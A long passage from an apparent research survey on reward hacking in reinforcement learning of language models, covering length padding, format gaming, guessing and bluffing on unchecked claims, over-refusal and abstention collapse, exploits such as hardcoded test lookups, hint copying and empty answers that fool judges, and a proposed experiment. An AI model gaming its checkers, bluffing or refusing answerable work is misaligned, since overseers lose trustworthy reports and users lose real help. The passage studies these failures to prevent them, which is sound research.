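A reward computed by a program can cause the same kind of drift if it measures length. Developers often add a length term to the reward to curb long responses. When Li, Lou and colleagues added one to the task reward, responses shortened rapidly and the task reward fell, whatever weight they gave the term. Shortening responses is an easy shortcut to learn under GRPO because, when no response in a group solves the problem, the rewards differ only by length.

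Giving the length bonus only to correct responses did not always help. After 800 steps with one such reward, a model averaged 1,265 tokens on MATH500 and scored 60.5%, while a model trained with plain GRPO averaged 5,788 tokens and scored 87.2%. The two models scored almost the same on the harder AIME24, so the one trained with the length bonus had apparently learned to reason too little on the easier benchmark.

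The runs with an added length term are a clear case of soft gaming under a programmatic signal. The term rewarded brevity, which is a graded feature, and performance on the real task fell. These runs contradict the claim that only learned rewards cause drift, but they fit the narrower claim, suggested by the earlier comparison of graded and binary rewards, that a policy drifts when the signal rewards small changes.

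Mixed rewards can have the same weakness. Han and colleagues' own method uses a verifier to judge the final answer and a teacher model to find the first mistake in each wrong solution. The policy can then get credit for the correct steps before the mistake. A parameter λ sets how much credit, from none at 0 to as much as a correct solution at 1. Their runs all lasted 200 steps, with no KL penalty:

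| Training method | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the verifier alone | 61.7% | 1,279 |
| Teacher added, λ = 0 | 65.7% | 1,506 |
| Teacher added, λ = 0.5 | 64.7% | 1,481 |
| Teacher added, λ = 1 | 64.0% | 1,959 |

Moving from λ = 0 to λ = 1 made responses 30% longer and less accurate. Han and colleagues attribute this to length hacking. If every correct step before a mistake earns credit, the policy can write more easy steps before reaching the hard one. Their analysis also led them to treat any response that reaches the length limit as entirely wrong, because a teacher could otherwise credit a solution that avoided mistakes only because it never reached the difficult part.

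The padding is probably soft gaming, although Han and colleagues infer it from length and accuracy rather than measuring it in the text. Every run had the same amount of training, so the change came from the rule for giving credit. Training with λ = 1 still beat training with the verifier alone, so a policy can game part of a reward and improve overall.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, expected the same problem when they added a judge to a verifier. Their judge checks the policy's reasoning about a sound clip against a list of criteria, and longer reasoning can satisfy more of them, so they added a penalty that grows steadily with length. They had good reason to use a judge, because a reward for the final answer alone also rewards a model that picks the right option without attending to the audio. The explanation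 in such a response can be empty, and an answer checker cannot detect this.

### Checks on format and instructions

Many verifiers also reward following format instructions. In experiments by Liu, Yin and colleagues, a correct answer earned 1 point and the required format earned another 0.5. On problems it cannot solve, the policy may learn only the format. If all eight responses in a group are wrong and four have the right format, their rewards average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so the formatted responses get an advantage of +1 and the others −1.

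Learning to satisfy a format check is useful as long as developers want the format for its own sake. It becomes gaming if the policy satisfies the check in a way that defeats the instruction. Suppose a program checks whether a response mentions "budget" at least three times. The gaming is soft if the policy works the word into its sentences more and more awkwardly, making them less clear, and hard if it ends every response with "budget, budget, budget". The program and the reward are the same in both cases, so we can't predict from the type of signal which one will occur. Repeating the word at the end is easier to apply to any prompt, but a policy that already writes about budgets may pass the check without doing so.

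### Cautious wording and lists of candidates

Hedging can mean wording an answer cautiously, offering several answers or declining to answer. Reward signals treat these very differently.

A checker that scores only the final answer gives "The answer is probably 12" and "The answer is certainly 12" the same reward, so a policy cannot game it by sounding unsure. If training against such a checker makes a model's tone more or less confident, the change is a side effect. With a learned judge, either tone may earn a higher reward, so the same change could be soft gaming.

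Listing several candidate answers raises the expected reward only if the checker looks for the right answer anywhere in the response, as in the earlier four-option example. A penalty for wrong candidates can remove the incentive. If each one reduces the reward by 0.5, naming a candidate helps only when its probability of being right is above one third. A policy with three possible answers, at 40%, 30% and 20%, would then get the highest expected reward by naming only the first.

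Where a list of candidate answers is rewarded, a gradual increase in the number of candidates is soft gaming that depends entirely on what the checker accepts. In the evaluations by Han and colleagues, the program extracts only the last number or the content of a marked box, so earlier candidates don't count. Liu, Chen and colleagues state their training rule as 1 point if the response "contains the correct final answer". Taken literally, that rule would reward lists, and longer responses would have more chances to include the right number. However, the software that applies the rule may extract only one answer, which would remove the incentive.

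### Guessing and declining to answer

An exact-match reward with no penalty for errors favours guessing. If a policy has probability p of being right, guessing gets an average reward of p and "I don't know" gets zero, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Because GRPO strongly reinforces rare successes, even an occasional lucky guess can make the policy guess more often.

A penalty changes the choice. If a wrong answer costs c, guessing pays only when p is greater than c/(1 + c), which is 50% when a mistake costs as much as a correct answer earns. Alternatively, developers can pay for abstaining. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study rewards that pay b for a response that nobody checks and r for one that a checker accepts. In this setting, answering is worth more when

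p × r / b > 1

When b is zero, as in an ordinary exact-match reward, the left side has no upper limit and the policy should always answer. More confident guessing under such a reward is soft gaming if developers wanted the model to admit uncertainty, because reward rises while its answers become less honest. If they only wanted as many correct answers as possible, guessing is what they asked for. In both cases, the reward favours guessing, even under light training.

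Rewarding abstention too heavily has the opposite effect. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on grade-school mathematics, where it was right about 70% of the time when it answered. If a correct answer earns 1 point, the formula puts the threshold at b = 0.70. When the reward for abstaining was high enough, every run collapsed, which they define as the model answering at most 20% of the test problems. A collapsed model declines many problems it could have solved.

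A programmatic reward can also encourage over-refusal without a special reward for abstaining. Suppose a policy is trained to answer questions about pictures. For 30% of the questions, the correct answer is "the picture does not show this", and the rest have four options. A policy that can't read the pictures gets an average reward of 0.3 if it always gives that answer, and 0.175 if it always guesses among the four options. Rewarding only the final answer would therefore teach it to refuse, even though most of the questions can be answered from the picture. The mix of questions creates this incentive, so a longer training run would not be needed to explain it.

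### Bluffing and the effect of more training

Bottman and Oblomkov's main experiments concern claims that a checker cannot confirm. In one task, a model decides whether a short Python function is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give an input that makes the function fail, which a program can test, or it can answer "correct", which no set of tests can fully confirm. The reward is r for a working counterexample and b for any claim of correctness, including a false one. The team left these claims unchecked so that every buggy function would represent one whose bug the tests miss.

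A model that claims a buggy function is correct is bluffing, and the bluff is always rewarded. Suppose r is 1, b is 0.8 and the model's counterexamples work 73.5% of the time, as they did for one of the two code models before training. Trying to find the bug then gets an average reward of 0.735, while bluffing gets 0.8. A policy that always bluffs gets most of the available reward without doing the task, which is hard gaming, though the model may learn to do this gradually.

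The experiments covered two code models, logic puzzles with a similar structure, and the abstention task. The team counted a run as surviving if the model still gave the honest verdict in at least 60% of the relevant cases, and as collapsed if it did so in at most 20%. No run collapsed when p × r / b was above 1, using the value of p measured before training. Below 1, runs collapsed unless the model improved at the checked task quickly enough. After one collapse on the logic puzzles, a simple classifier could still recover the true answer from the model's internal activity, so the model still had the information it needed to answer honestly.

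To test whether the checker itself mattered, the researchers compared it with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the starting model's success rate. Both therefore gave the same average reward at the start, but only the checker gave more as the model improved. With p × r / b at 0.95 on the logic puzzles, they trained four runs with each reward for 160 steps. All four checker runs first became less honest and then recovered, ending with 68% to 85% honest verdicts, while all four lottery runs collapsed.

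This is unusually clean evidence that the reward can determine the outcome when the amount of training is the same. It does not favour either learned or programmatic signals, because simple programs can run both the checker and the lottery. The outcome depended on whether the reward was given for real improvement.

The recovery also counts against a simple version of the optimization explanation, in which more training leads to more gaming. Even above the threshold, some runs dipped towards bluffing before they became honest, and on code the honest share fell nearly to zero. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute the dip to the reward for calling correct functions correct, which early in training also makes the model more likely to call buggy ones correct. This effect fades once the model's answers on the correct functions have settled. A researcher who stopped such a run when honesty was lowest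 would conclude that training had taught the model to bluff, even though the bluffing would have disappeared with more training.

Raising the reward for counterexamples prevented bluffing, but raising it too far made the models over-cautious. With p × r / b at 2, both code models recognized correct functions about as often as before training. At 3, they recognized only 45% and 52% of them and called many of the rest buggy. A developer can also start with a generous reward and lower it later. On the harder logic puzzles, models that started with a more generous reward and ended at a ratio of 0.92 stayed at least 67% honest in three runs. Models trained at 0.92 from the beginning fell to between 4% and 15% honest, and after 160 steps none was above 47%.

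## How the signal and the optimization combine

In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, whether a model stayed honest depended both on the reward and on how quickly training improved its real skill. The signal and the optimization also interact in the basic mathematics of training. The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows this most simply:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

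The effect of lowering β depends on whether the reward is pass-or-fail or graded.

### Pass-or-fail rewards

A verifier gives every accepted response the same reward, so the formula multiplies all of their probabilities by the same factor. If the starting policy answers a prompt correctly 20% of the time, gives an accepted error 1% of the time and gives a rejected answer the other 79%, the hacked share (the share of accepted responses that are errors) is 1/21, or 4.8%. Lowering β makes correct answers and accepted errors more common, but the hacked share stays at 4.8%.

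On a harder prompt, the policy might be correct only 0.01% of the time and still produce accepted errors 1% of the time. The hacked share is then 99%, and again β has no effect on it. The probabilities of the responses themselves change a great deal:

| | Easier prompt: correct | Easier prompt: accepted errors | Harder prompt: correct | Harder prompt: accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
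| β = 1 | 40.0% | 2.0% | 0.03% | 2.7% |
| β = 0.5 | 63.1% | 3.2% | 0.07% | 6.9% |
| β = 0.1 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0.99% | 98.6% |

On both prompts, strong optimization only removed the rejected responses, and the starting policy determined the mix of correct responses and accepted errors that remained. On the harder prompt, accepted errors went from 1% of responses to nearly all of them, so strong optimization can fairly be said to have produced hard gaming there. On the easier prompt, the same optimization made the policy right 95% of the time.

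Figures for a whole training set can hide this. Before training, the hacked share across the two prompts combined is 9%, because nearly all the accepted responses come from the easier one. As β falls, the two prompts come to supply equal numbers of accepted responses, and the combined share rises to 52% even though neither prompt's own share changes. Li and colleagues derive this effect in general, and in their experimental setting it raised the combined share by 5.7 percentage points. A rising hacked share across many prompts is therefore weak evidence that training favours exploits over solutions.

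As the KL penalty's weight β approaches zero, the best policy becomes the starting policy with its rejected responses filtered out. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, of all the policies that always pass the verifier, this one is closest to the starting policy in KL divergence. With no KL penalty, the objective gives every policy that always passes the same value, including one that only produces exploits. Many RLVR runs have no KL penalty, so which of these policies they reach depends on the steps training takes.

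### Graded rewards

With a graded reward, more optimization can change the mixture. The ratio between two kinds of response follows

new ratio = old ratio × exp(difference in reward/β)

Suppose a reward model gives an exploit 1.2 points and a correct answer 1.0, and the policy starts with one exploit for every 20 correct answers, a ratio of 0.05. At β = 0.1, the ratio rises to 0.05 × e², or 0.37. At β = 0.05, it rises to 0.05 × e⁴, or 2.7, so exploits outnumber correct answers. The two are equally common when β is about 0.067. If the exploit scored 0.8 instead, the ratio would fall to 0.007 at β = 0.1. Whether harder optimization helps or harms therefore depends on which response gets the higher score.

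Drift follows from the same formula. If response lengths form a bell curve and a reward model adds 0.1 points for each standard deviation of length, the best policy's average length rises by 0.1/β standard deviations, which is one at β = 0.1 and two at β = 0.05. This shift begins with the lightest optimization and grows in proportion to 1/β, whereas an exploit's frequency relative to correct answers grows exponentially with 1/β but may start out tiny. An exploit that begins a million times rarer than correct answers, with the same 0.2-point reward advantage, is still about 18,000 times rarer at β = 0.05.

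A developer could therefore see drift long before seeing a trick, as the optimization explanation predicts. But the derivation assumes a graded signal, from either a program or a model, that scores some rare exploit above honest work.

The formula leaves out two features of real training. It treats every prompt separately, while a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. It also uses the reward of every possible response, while training only reinforces responses that the policy samples.

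### Hack bias and leakage

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin analyse what happens when training changes shared parameters in small steps. They assume that the verifier never changes and accepts every correct response, and that each step follows the exact gradient of the average reward. In parameter space, let s_G be the direction that raises the log-probability of correct responses fastest, s_H the direction for accepted errors and s_N the direction for rejected responses. If the verifier accepts a share p of all responses and the hacked share is q, then

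growth rate of log(accepted errors/correct responses) = p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q × ‖s_H − s_G‖²]

The sign of the expression in square brackets determines whether the hacked share grows or shrinks, and the factor p(1 − p) affects only how fast.

The second term in the brackets is the hack bias. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses, so training reinforces them more strongly as that share grows. The squared distance measures how far apart the directions for errors and correct responses are. If the directions were identical, training could not favour either kind of response. The hack bias is never negative, and it creates a feedback loop because a larger hacked share increases it.

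The first term is correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when the change that makes correct responses more likely than rejected ones also makes errors more likely relative to correct responses. For example, a coding model that learns to read test files carefully may solve more problems but may also find more opportunities to hardcode the answers. Leakage is negative when learning the task makes the probability of correct responses grow faster than that of errors, and it can then outweigh the hack bias.

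The terms are easy to calculate for a policy with one prompt and three possible responses, one of each kind. If each response has its own adjustable score, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2q. Their sum is 2q − 1, so the hacked share grows when q is above one half and shrinks when it is below. On the easier prompt from the earlier table, the sum is −0.90 and training reduces the hacked share. On the harder prompt, it is 0.98 and training increases the share. Gradient training therefore raises the ratio of the more common accepted response to the less common one, whereas the KL-regularized optimum would have kept that ratio fixed.

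Moya and colleagues then varied the initial leakage in a small simulated task, setting it at +1, −1 or −3 by changing only the features of the rejected responses. Each run began with an acceptance rate of 67%, a hacked share of 30% and a hack bias of 1.2. With a leakage of +1, correctness rose briefly and then fell. At −1 it improved for longer before falling, and at −3 it improved throughout. The verifier accepted the same errors at the same initial rate in all three cases, and the training procedure was identical, so the signal's errors and the amount of training alone cannot explain the difference.

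They also tested a real language model, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2. The model had to use a table to convert six digits into a twelve-digit answer, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, which used only 320 responses. The share of answers the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

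Filtering cannot explain this result, because it raises the probability of every accepted response on every prompt and so can never make correct answers less common. The updates must have favoured copying over solving, although both earned the same reward. But the fine-tuning had deliberately taught the model to copy the hint, so the experiment does not show how a model would discover such a trick by itself.

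### Why the reward cannot reveal the hacked share

A developer cannot tell from a rising reward alone whether the policy is solving the task. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing a situation in which every response the verifier accepts is correct with one in which some accepted responses are wrong. The verifier returns the same rewards in both, so if the random choices are the same, the policy writes the same responses and the algorithm makes the same updates. The training records are then identical, and any automatic monitor that uses only these records must give the same result for both. It will either raise a false alarm in the first situation or miss the exploits in the second.

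Knowing that exploits exist doesn't show which accepted responses are exploits. Any accepted response is a solution under one possible definition of correctness and an exploit under another, and both definitions fit the same record. A method that suppresses exploits under one definition would therefore suppress correct responses under the other. This limit also applies to KL penalties and other constraints that use only the policy and the verifier, so none of them can guarantee fewer exploits without losing some correct answers.

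The proof assumes that the monitor knows nothing about the task beyond what the verifier provides. A person who reads a program and sees that it only prints the expected outputs has additional information. In the digit task, the team checked a random quarter of the accepted responses for correctness and used the results to adjust the updates. Correctness reached 95.2%, compared with 2.2% without the checks. Checking all the accepted responses raised it to 97.2%.

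### Errors that work on many prompts

An update based on one prompt also changes the policy's responses to other prompts. Li and colleagues studied this with 64 single-digit multiplication problems and a transformer of about 100,000 parameters. Each problem had only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate every probability exactly. The verifier accepted the correct product and one designated wrong answer for each problem, so the static false-positive rate was the same in every condition. The team varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

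Before reinforcement learning, the hacked share averaged 12.8% across problems. When every problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training reduced the share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16.0%, but runs varied so much that this small increase could be chance. The contrast was much greater when the team used GRPO with sampled responses, as language-model developers do. In the selected GRPO runs, the share fell by about 10 percentage points when each problem had its own wrong answer and rose by about 66 points when all problems shared one.

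Training raises the probability of a wrong answer on problems where it is accepted and lowers it where it is rejected, because a rejected answer earns less than the average. These effects combine because the policy uses the same parameters for every problem. In a simplified case where the policy gives a certain wrong answer equally often on every problem, the combined effect is to make that answer more likely if the share of problems where it is accepted exceeds the policy's current pass rate. An error that works on 30% of problems would therefore become more common while the policy passes 20% of the time, and less common once it passes 60%. For this reason alone, an exploit can spread early in training and decline later. Li and colleagues caution that this calculation covers only one of the ways problems affect each other, and that the remaining effects were about as large.

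The strength of optimization also mattered. When each problem had its own wrong answer and the optimizer was Adam, all ten runs reduced the hacked share at the three lowest learning rates. At the two highest, all ten runs increased it and accuracy collapsed, so changing the learning rate alone reversed the effect. A KL penalty was harmful here because it pulled the policy back towards the original mixture. Raising its coefficient β to 0.3 prevented training from reducing the hacked share, and accuracy was 82.1% instead of 97.8%.

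The value of improving the signal depended on how strongly the team then optimized against it. The clearest example came from two ways of repairing a verifier. The starting model sometimes gave a wrong answer that the verifier accepted on every problem, and sometimes one that it accepted only on that problem. One repair removed the shared error and the other removed all the individual ones, so each eliminated 64 accepted errors. At a learning rate of 0.001, removing the shared error led to 98.7% accuracy and removing the individual errors led to 90.9%. Tripling the learning rate widened the gap from 8 percentage points to 38.

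These results come from a tiny model, and the team inserted the errors through initial training. A shared error was always the same two-digit answer, whereas a coding agent may cheat on many tasks with the same idea but different text. It is still a conjecture that the same pattern holds in large models.

### How often a policy meets a rewarded exploit

According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of studies on verifier errors, a policy can exploit a systematic error only if it can reach whatever triggers it. Exposure, which is propensity times false-positive rate, turns this condition into a number:

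expected rewarded exploits per step = samples per step × propensity × false-positive rate

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin tested whether exposure predicts which exploit a policy will learn first. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on math problems, with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. The exploits were 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" or an unsupported claim that the answer is correct. Before training, the team measured how often each judge accepted each pattern across 471 problems.

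Before fine-tuning, only 19 of the model's 174,760 sampled responses contained one of these patterns, so the team fine-tuned it to produce them more often. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the fine-tuning examples, and the team rotated these shares across three versions of the model. The same judge therefore scored policies that favoured different exploits, while its false-positive rates remained fixed.

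The main experiment had 36 GRPO runs with seven judges. Each run lasted 300 steps, with 256 responses per step and no KL penalty. The team counted a pattern as exploited when accepted wrong answers of that kind rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs, and the pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first in all 12. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate was first in only six, and the pattern with the highest propensity in two. In five runs, the first pattern exploited had the highest product of false-positive rate and propensity but not the highest value of either.

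In these runs, no pattern that started with fewer than 1.92 expected rewarded exploits per step met the test for exploitation. On hard problems, the leading pattern started at or above that level in 13 runs with seeded exploits, and 12 of those runs ended in exploitation. No exploitation occurred in the eight runs where it started below that level.

Because the 14 patterns together replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, Lyu and colleagues ran six further tests with only two patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs in which one pattern had the higher propensity and the other the higher false-positive rate. Exposure predicted the first exploit in all six. The table shows one run for each pair:

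| Pattern exploited first | Propensity | False-positive rate | Expected rewards per step | The other pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Expected rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | An empty explanation | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 |
| An opening brace | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 |
| An empty explanation | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | A fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 |

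The same product gives an estimate of when exploitation will begin. Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step, 2% of them follow a certain pattern, and the judge accepts that pattern 60% of the time. Then 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 gives about 3.1 rewarded exploits per step. A curve that Lyu and colleagues fitted to their main runs gives

steps before exploitation ≈ 281/(expected rewarded exploits per step)^1.03

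which is about 89 steps here, with a 90% range of roughly 47 to 166. The first row of the table is close to this example. The formula predicted step 82 for that run, and exploitation began at step 60. All six two-pattern runs began earlier than the central estimate, though within the predicted range.

Exposure predicts which exploit appears first better than it predicts which one dominates at the end. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other pattern replaced the first, in one case after 10 steps. The replacement always had the higher false-positive rate. Early in training, an exploit competes mostly with failed attempts, so one that the policy samples often collects rewards fastest. Once one exploit fills most of each group, only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can earn above-average reward. The judge's false-positive rates therefore matter more as optimization continues.

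This also shows how a yes-or-no judge can act like a graded signal. Each verdict gives a reward of 0 or 1, but a pattern that works on 90% of problems gets a higher average reward than one that works on 61%. Because the policy shares its parameters across problems, training can favour the pattern with the higher average, much as it favours outputs that a reward model scores higher.

The evidence is limited because Lyu and colleagues trained one small policy, used language-model judges rather than programs with loopholes, and created the propensities themselves. Their 12 exploited runs also started from only three versions of the model. The threshold of 1.92 probably depends on run length, since the patterns had received between 234 and 804 rewards before exploitation began.

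A much longer run could make up for a lower propensity. At the original rate of 19 in 174,760, a run with R1-Zero's 5.3 million responses would contain about 580 of these empty answers. That would be enough to matter if a judge accepted most of them, but the count covers all 14 patterns, and the policy might stop producing them long before the run ends.

The onset of hacking may also be harder to predict in other settings. Deng and colleagues found that the training recipe strongly affected when hacking began, and that a higher initial rate did not always lead to an earlier onset. An audit before training therefore cannot replace information about the training itself.

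### The effect of difficult prompts

All the exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' main runs occurred on hard problems. The original policy solved about 17% of these and 76% of the easy ones. In seven of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited the judge on hard problems only, and no pair showed the reverse. Some patterns on easy problems did not spread even with as many as 9.4 expected rewarded exploits per step.

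Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted 19% to 23% of all responses on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. An accepted exploit was therefore more unusual within its GRPO group on hard problems, and its advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on easy ones. In the earlier example, the judge accepts the exploit 60% of the time. Training reinforces the exploit in a hard group, where that rate is well above average, but discourages it in an easy group, where the rate is slightly below average, even though the exposure is the same.

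The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference. But Wu and Tang's coding experiment suggests the same conclusion, since Phi-4-mini did not go back to rewriting the tests when the problems were easy enough to solve.

Difficulty can also change how often a model attempts an exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle, each with built-in ways to cheat and five levels of difficulty. The rate of hacking rose with difficulty for most models and games. No training took place, so the way GRPO calculates rewards cannot explain this result. Harder tasks may therefore increase hacking both by making models more likely to cheat and by making each successful cheat count for more in training. Each model played each game only ten times per difficulty level, so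 the individual rates are rough.

Task difficulty also changed between RLHF and reasoning training. Developers use RLVR to teach models to solve problems they often fail, while most ordinary chat prompts have many acceptable answers. Harder tasks could make hard gaming more common even if the false-positive rate and the number of samples stayed the same.

### When a product has no single cause

While the policy's habits are still close to their starting point, the expected number of rewarded exploits in a run is

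steps × samples per step × propensity × false-positive rate

Steps and samples are part of optimization strength, and the false-positive rate is a property of the signal. Propensity is part of neither, since it depends on the starting model, the task and the available tools. If any of these four factors is zero, the policy never earns a reward for the exploit.

Imagine two training methods that both start from a policy with a 1% propensity. One uses 64 samples per step and a signal that accepts the exploit 10% of the time. The other uses 512 samples and a signal that accepts it 80% of the time. Changing the signal and the number of samples separately gives four possible runs:

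| Expected rewarded exploits per step | Signal accepts 10% | Signal accepts 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 64 samples per step | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 512 samples per step | 0.51 | 4.1 |

Only the last combination exceeds the level at which Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation. A researcher who always used 512 samples would find that changing the signal made the difference, while one who always used the more lenient signal would find that increasing the number of samples did. Both would be right about their own comparison, but neither would have shown that the other factor was unimportant. In this example, each change multiplies the number of rewarded exploits by eight, so there is no reason to call either the real cause.

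We can still ask which factor differed more between two actual training methods, or which one a developer could change more easily. The answers may vary by exploit. Extra sampling adds little if the policy already produces an exploit often, but it may determine whether a short run finds a rare one.

Drift doesn't depend on such a discovery. A short run could therefore produce drift under a reward model but no gaming under a verifier, even if the verifier's flaw would do far more damage in a longer run.

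## Experiments that could separate the two explanations

Researchers would have to vary the reward signal and the amount of optimization independently, with the same task and the same starting model, to find out how much each contributes to gaming. A factorial experiment does this by testing every combination, which also shows whether the effect of one depends on the other. One such experiment could compare four reward signals: binary and graded rewards from a program, and binary and graded rewards from a trained network. It would apply several amounts of optimization to each.

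### The task and the starting policy

Programming problems suit this experiment because a policy can game them in both ways and hidden tests can measure real success. Suppose researchers collect 1,000 short problems. Each prompt shows four example tests with their expected outputs, and the reward depends on those four tests alone. Another 100 tests per problem, which the policy never sees, serve as the gold measure. The experiment needs these hidden tests because, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves, researchers cannot detect accepted errors from a training record alone.

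A lookup table of the four example inputs and outputs earns full reward on any problem and fails nearly all the hidden tests, so a hard exploit is always available. Soft gaming is also possible because programs can gradually get longer or gain reassuring comments or special cases while staying mostly sound. Half of the problems should be ones the starting policy solves 5% to 20% of the time, and the other half ones it solves 40% to 70% of the time, because earlier experiments found more exploitation on hard problems.

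Every run in the main comparison starts from the same model of about 4 billion parameters, lightly fine-tuned so that it writes lookup tables in 0.1% of responses. The training loss divides by a constant instead of by response length, so that the length bias of the original GRPO loss isn't mistaken for gaming.

The policy has no tools, and its code runs in an isolated process that returns only the function's outputs, so the policy can't alter the tests, the network or the record of rewards. Without these limits, a difference between reward signals might only reflect a difference in access, which had the largest effect in the earlier comparisons of verifiers.

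### A network that imitates the checker

| Source | Binary reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 1 if the code passes all four example tests, otherwise 0 | Share of the four tests passed |
| Distilled network | 1 if the network predicts that all four tests pass, otherwise 0 | Average predicted probability of passing each test |

To train the distilled network to predict the program's verdicts, researchers would run the program on about 200,000 responses from the starting policy and record which tests each response passed. The network and the program both take the problem, the four tests and the response as input. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* recommends fuzzing verifiers before training, which means feeding them many unusual inputs to find out what they wrongly accept. Adding those inputs to the network's training data would also cover cases that the starting policy rarely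 produces.

The most informative comparison in the design is between the program and its distilled copy. The earlier experiments that replaced a program with a model also changed which errors the signal accepted, but a distilled checker at first accepts nearly the same errors as the program, including the lookup tables.

If the network copied the program perfectly, the source of the reward could make no difference, because identical rewards lead to identical updates. Any systematic difference between the two sets of runs must therefore come from responses that the network and the program score differently. Some responses will be scored differently, because the network learns from a limited sample and training pushes the policy towards responses outside that sample.

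Training on the network could end in several ways:

- The policy adopts lookup tables, as it does under the program. The form of gaming would then depend on the errors the signal accepts, whether a program or a network computes the reward.
- The policy drifts towards long or heavily commented code, and lookup tables stay rare. This would be strong support for the signal explanation, because the two signals gave nearly the same verdicts at the start.
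- The policy finds a new trick, such as a string of symbols that the network scores highly. Learned signals would then add hard exploits of their own, contrary to the idea that they mainly cause drift.

Networks are not very good at predicting what code will do, so the copy may not reach about 95% agreement with the program on new responses, including within each kind of wrong response. In that case, the researchers would have to use easier problems.

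### Cutting a preference model's scores to pass or fail

The reverse experiment would convert a learned reward to the pass-or-fail form of a verifier's. Researchers would fit a preference model to people's comparisons of programs, then train some policies on its continuous scores and others on the same scores converted to pass or fail using a threshold. If graded rewards cause drift, the policies trained on pass-or-fail scores should drift less.

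Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, applied such a cut to a mathematics reward model, though they did not train on the result. They collected 750 responses to 250 problems whose answers are hard to check, and compared several thresholds with programs that match answers:

| Checker | Correct responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate program | 68.4% | 0.0% |
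| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, threshold 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% |
| Reward model, threshold 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% |

None of these thresholds makes the reward model behave like the program. At the strictest one, the reward model accepts fewer correct responses than the program and still accepts 18% of the wrong ones. Applying a threshold turns the reward into pass or fail but leaves much of what the model rewards unchanged, as the reverse contrast requires. But the threshold also determines how hard it is to pass, so the experiment should use one at which the reward model accepts the same share of the starting policy's responses as the program does.

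Tao and colleagues trained policies on a reward model's uncut scores, on a program's binary verdicts and on a hybrid of the two called HERO, all from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. HERO rescales the reward model's scores separately among the responses that the program accepts and those that it rejects. For example, rejected responses might score between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so a rejected response can never outscore an accepted one, however polished it is. When trained on problems that are easy to check, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 56.4% on four benchmarks with the reward model, 58.3% with the program and 62.0% with HERO. With problems that are hard to check, the averages were 55.1%, 47.4% and 56.8%, in the same order.

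These runs nearly cover half of the factorial design, but they changed the source and the shape of the reward together, because the reward model gave graded scores and the program gave binary ones. Tao and colleagues also measured only accuracy, so low accuracy after training with the program could mean that the policy gamed it or that the program rejected too many correct answers for the policy to learn much. The second is more likely here because the program rarely accepts wrong answers.

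### Setting the amount of optimization

Researchers could use best-of-n sampling for the weakest levels of optimization. They could sample 1,024 responses to each of 200 held-out problems and reuse them for every reward signal and every n up to 1,024, which covers up to 5.9 nats of KL divergence.

If a binary signal accepts 20% of the responses to a problem, best-of-n can move the distribution by at most log 5, or 1.6 nats. It also provides a baseline because it only filters out rejected responses. If reinforcement learning on the same signal raises the hacked share within single problems above that baseline, the updates must be favouring exploits over solutions.

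The reinforcement learning runs would use GRPO for 600 steps, with 16 responses to each of 16 problems per step, once with a KL penalty and once without. Shorter runs could miss exploits that are slow to develop. *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments in which researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Policies took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit six of them and never exploited the other two.

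Two models trained for the same number of steps may not learn the same amount. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) compares a binary and a graded reward from the same program-checking software, with the same number of steps and the same settings. On repairing annotations, the binary reward led to 75.2% verified solutions and the graded reward to 76.7%. On writing code, the binary reward led to 71.0% and the graded reward to 93.5%. The gap arises because a binary reward provides no signal when every attempt in a group fails. The comparison isolates the effect of using a binary or graded reward well, but it measures success with the same software that provides the reward, so it cannot detect gaming.

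In the proposed experiment, a policy that solves a problem 10% of the time would fail all 16 attempts in about 19% of groups, and those groups would produce no training signal. The researchers should therefore count the groups that did produce one and compare policies at equal counts, as well as at equal steps and equal KL.

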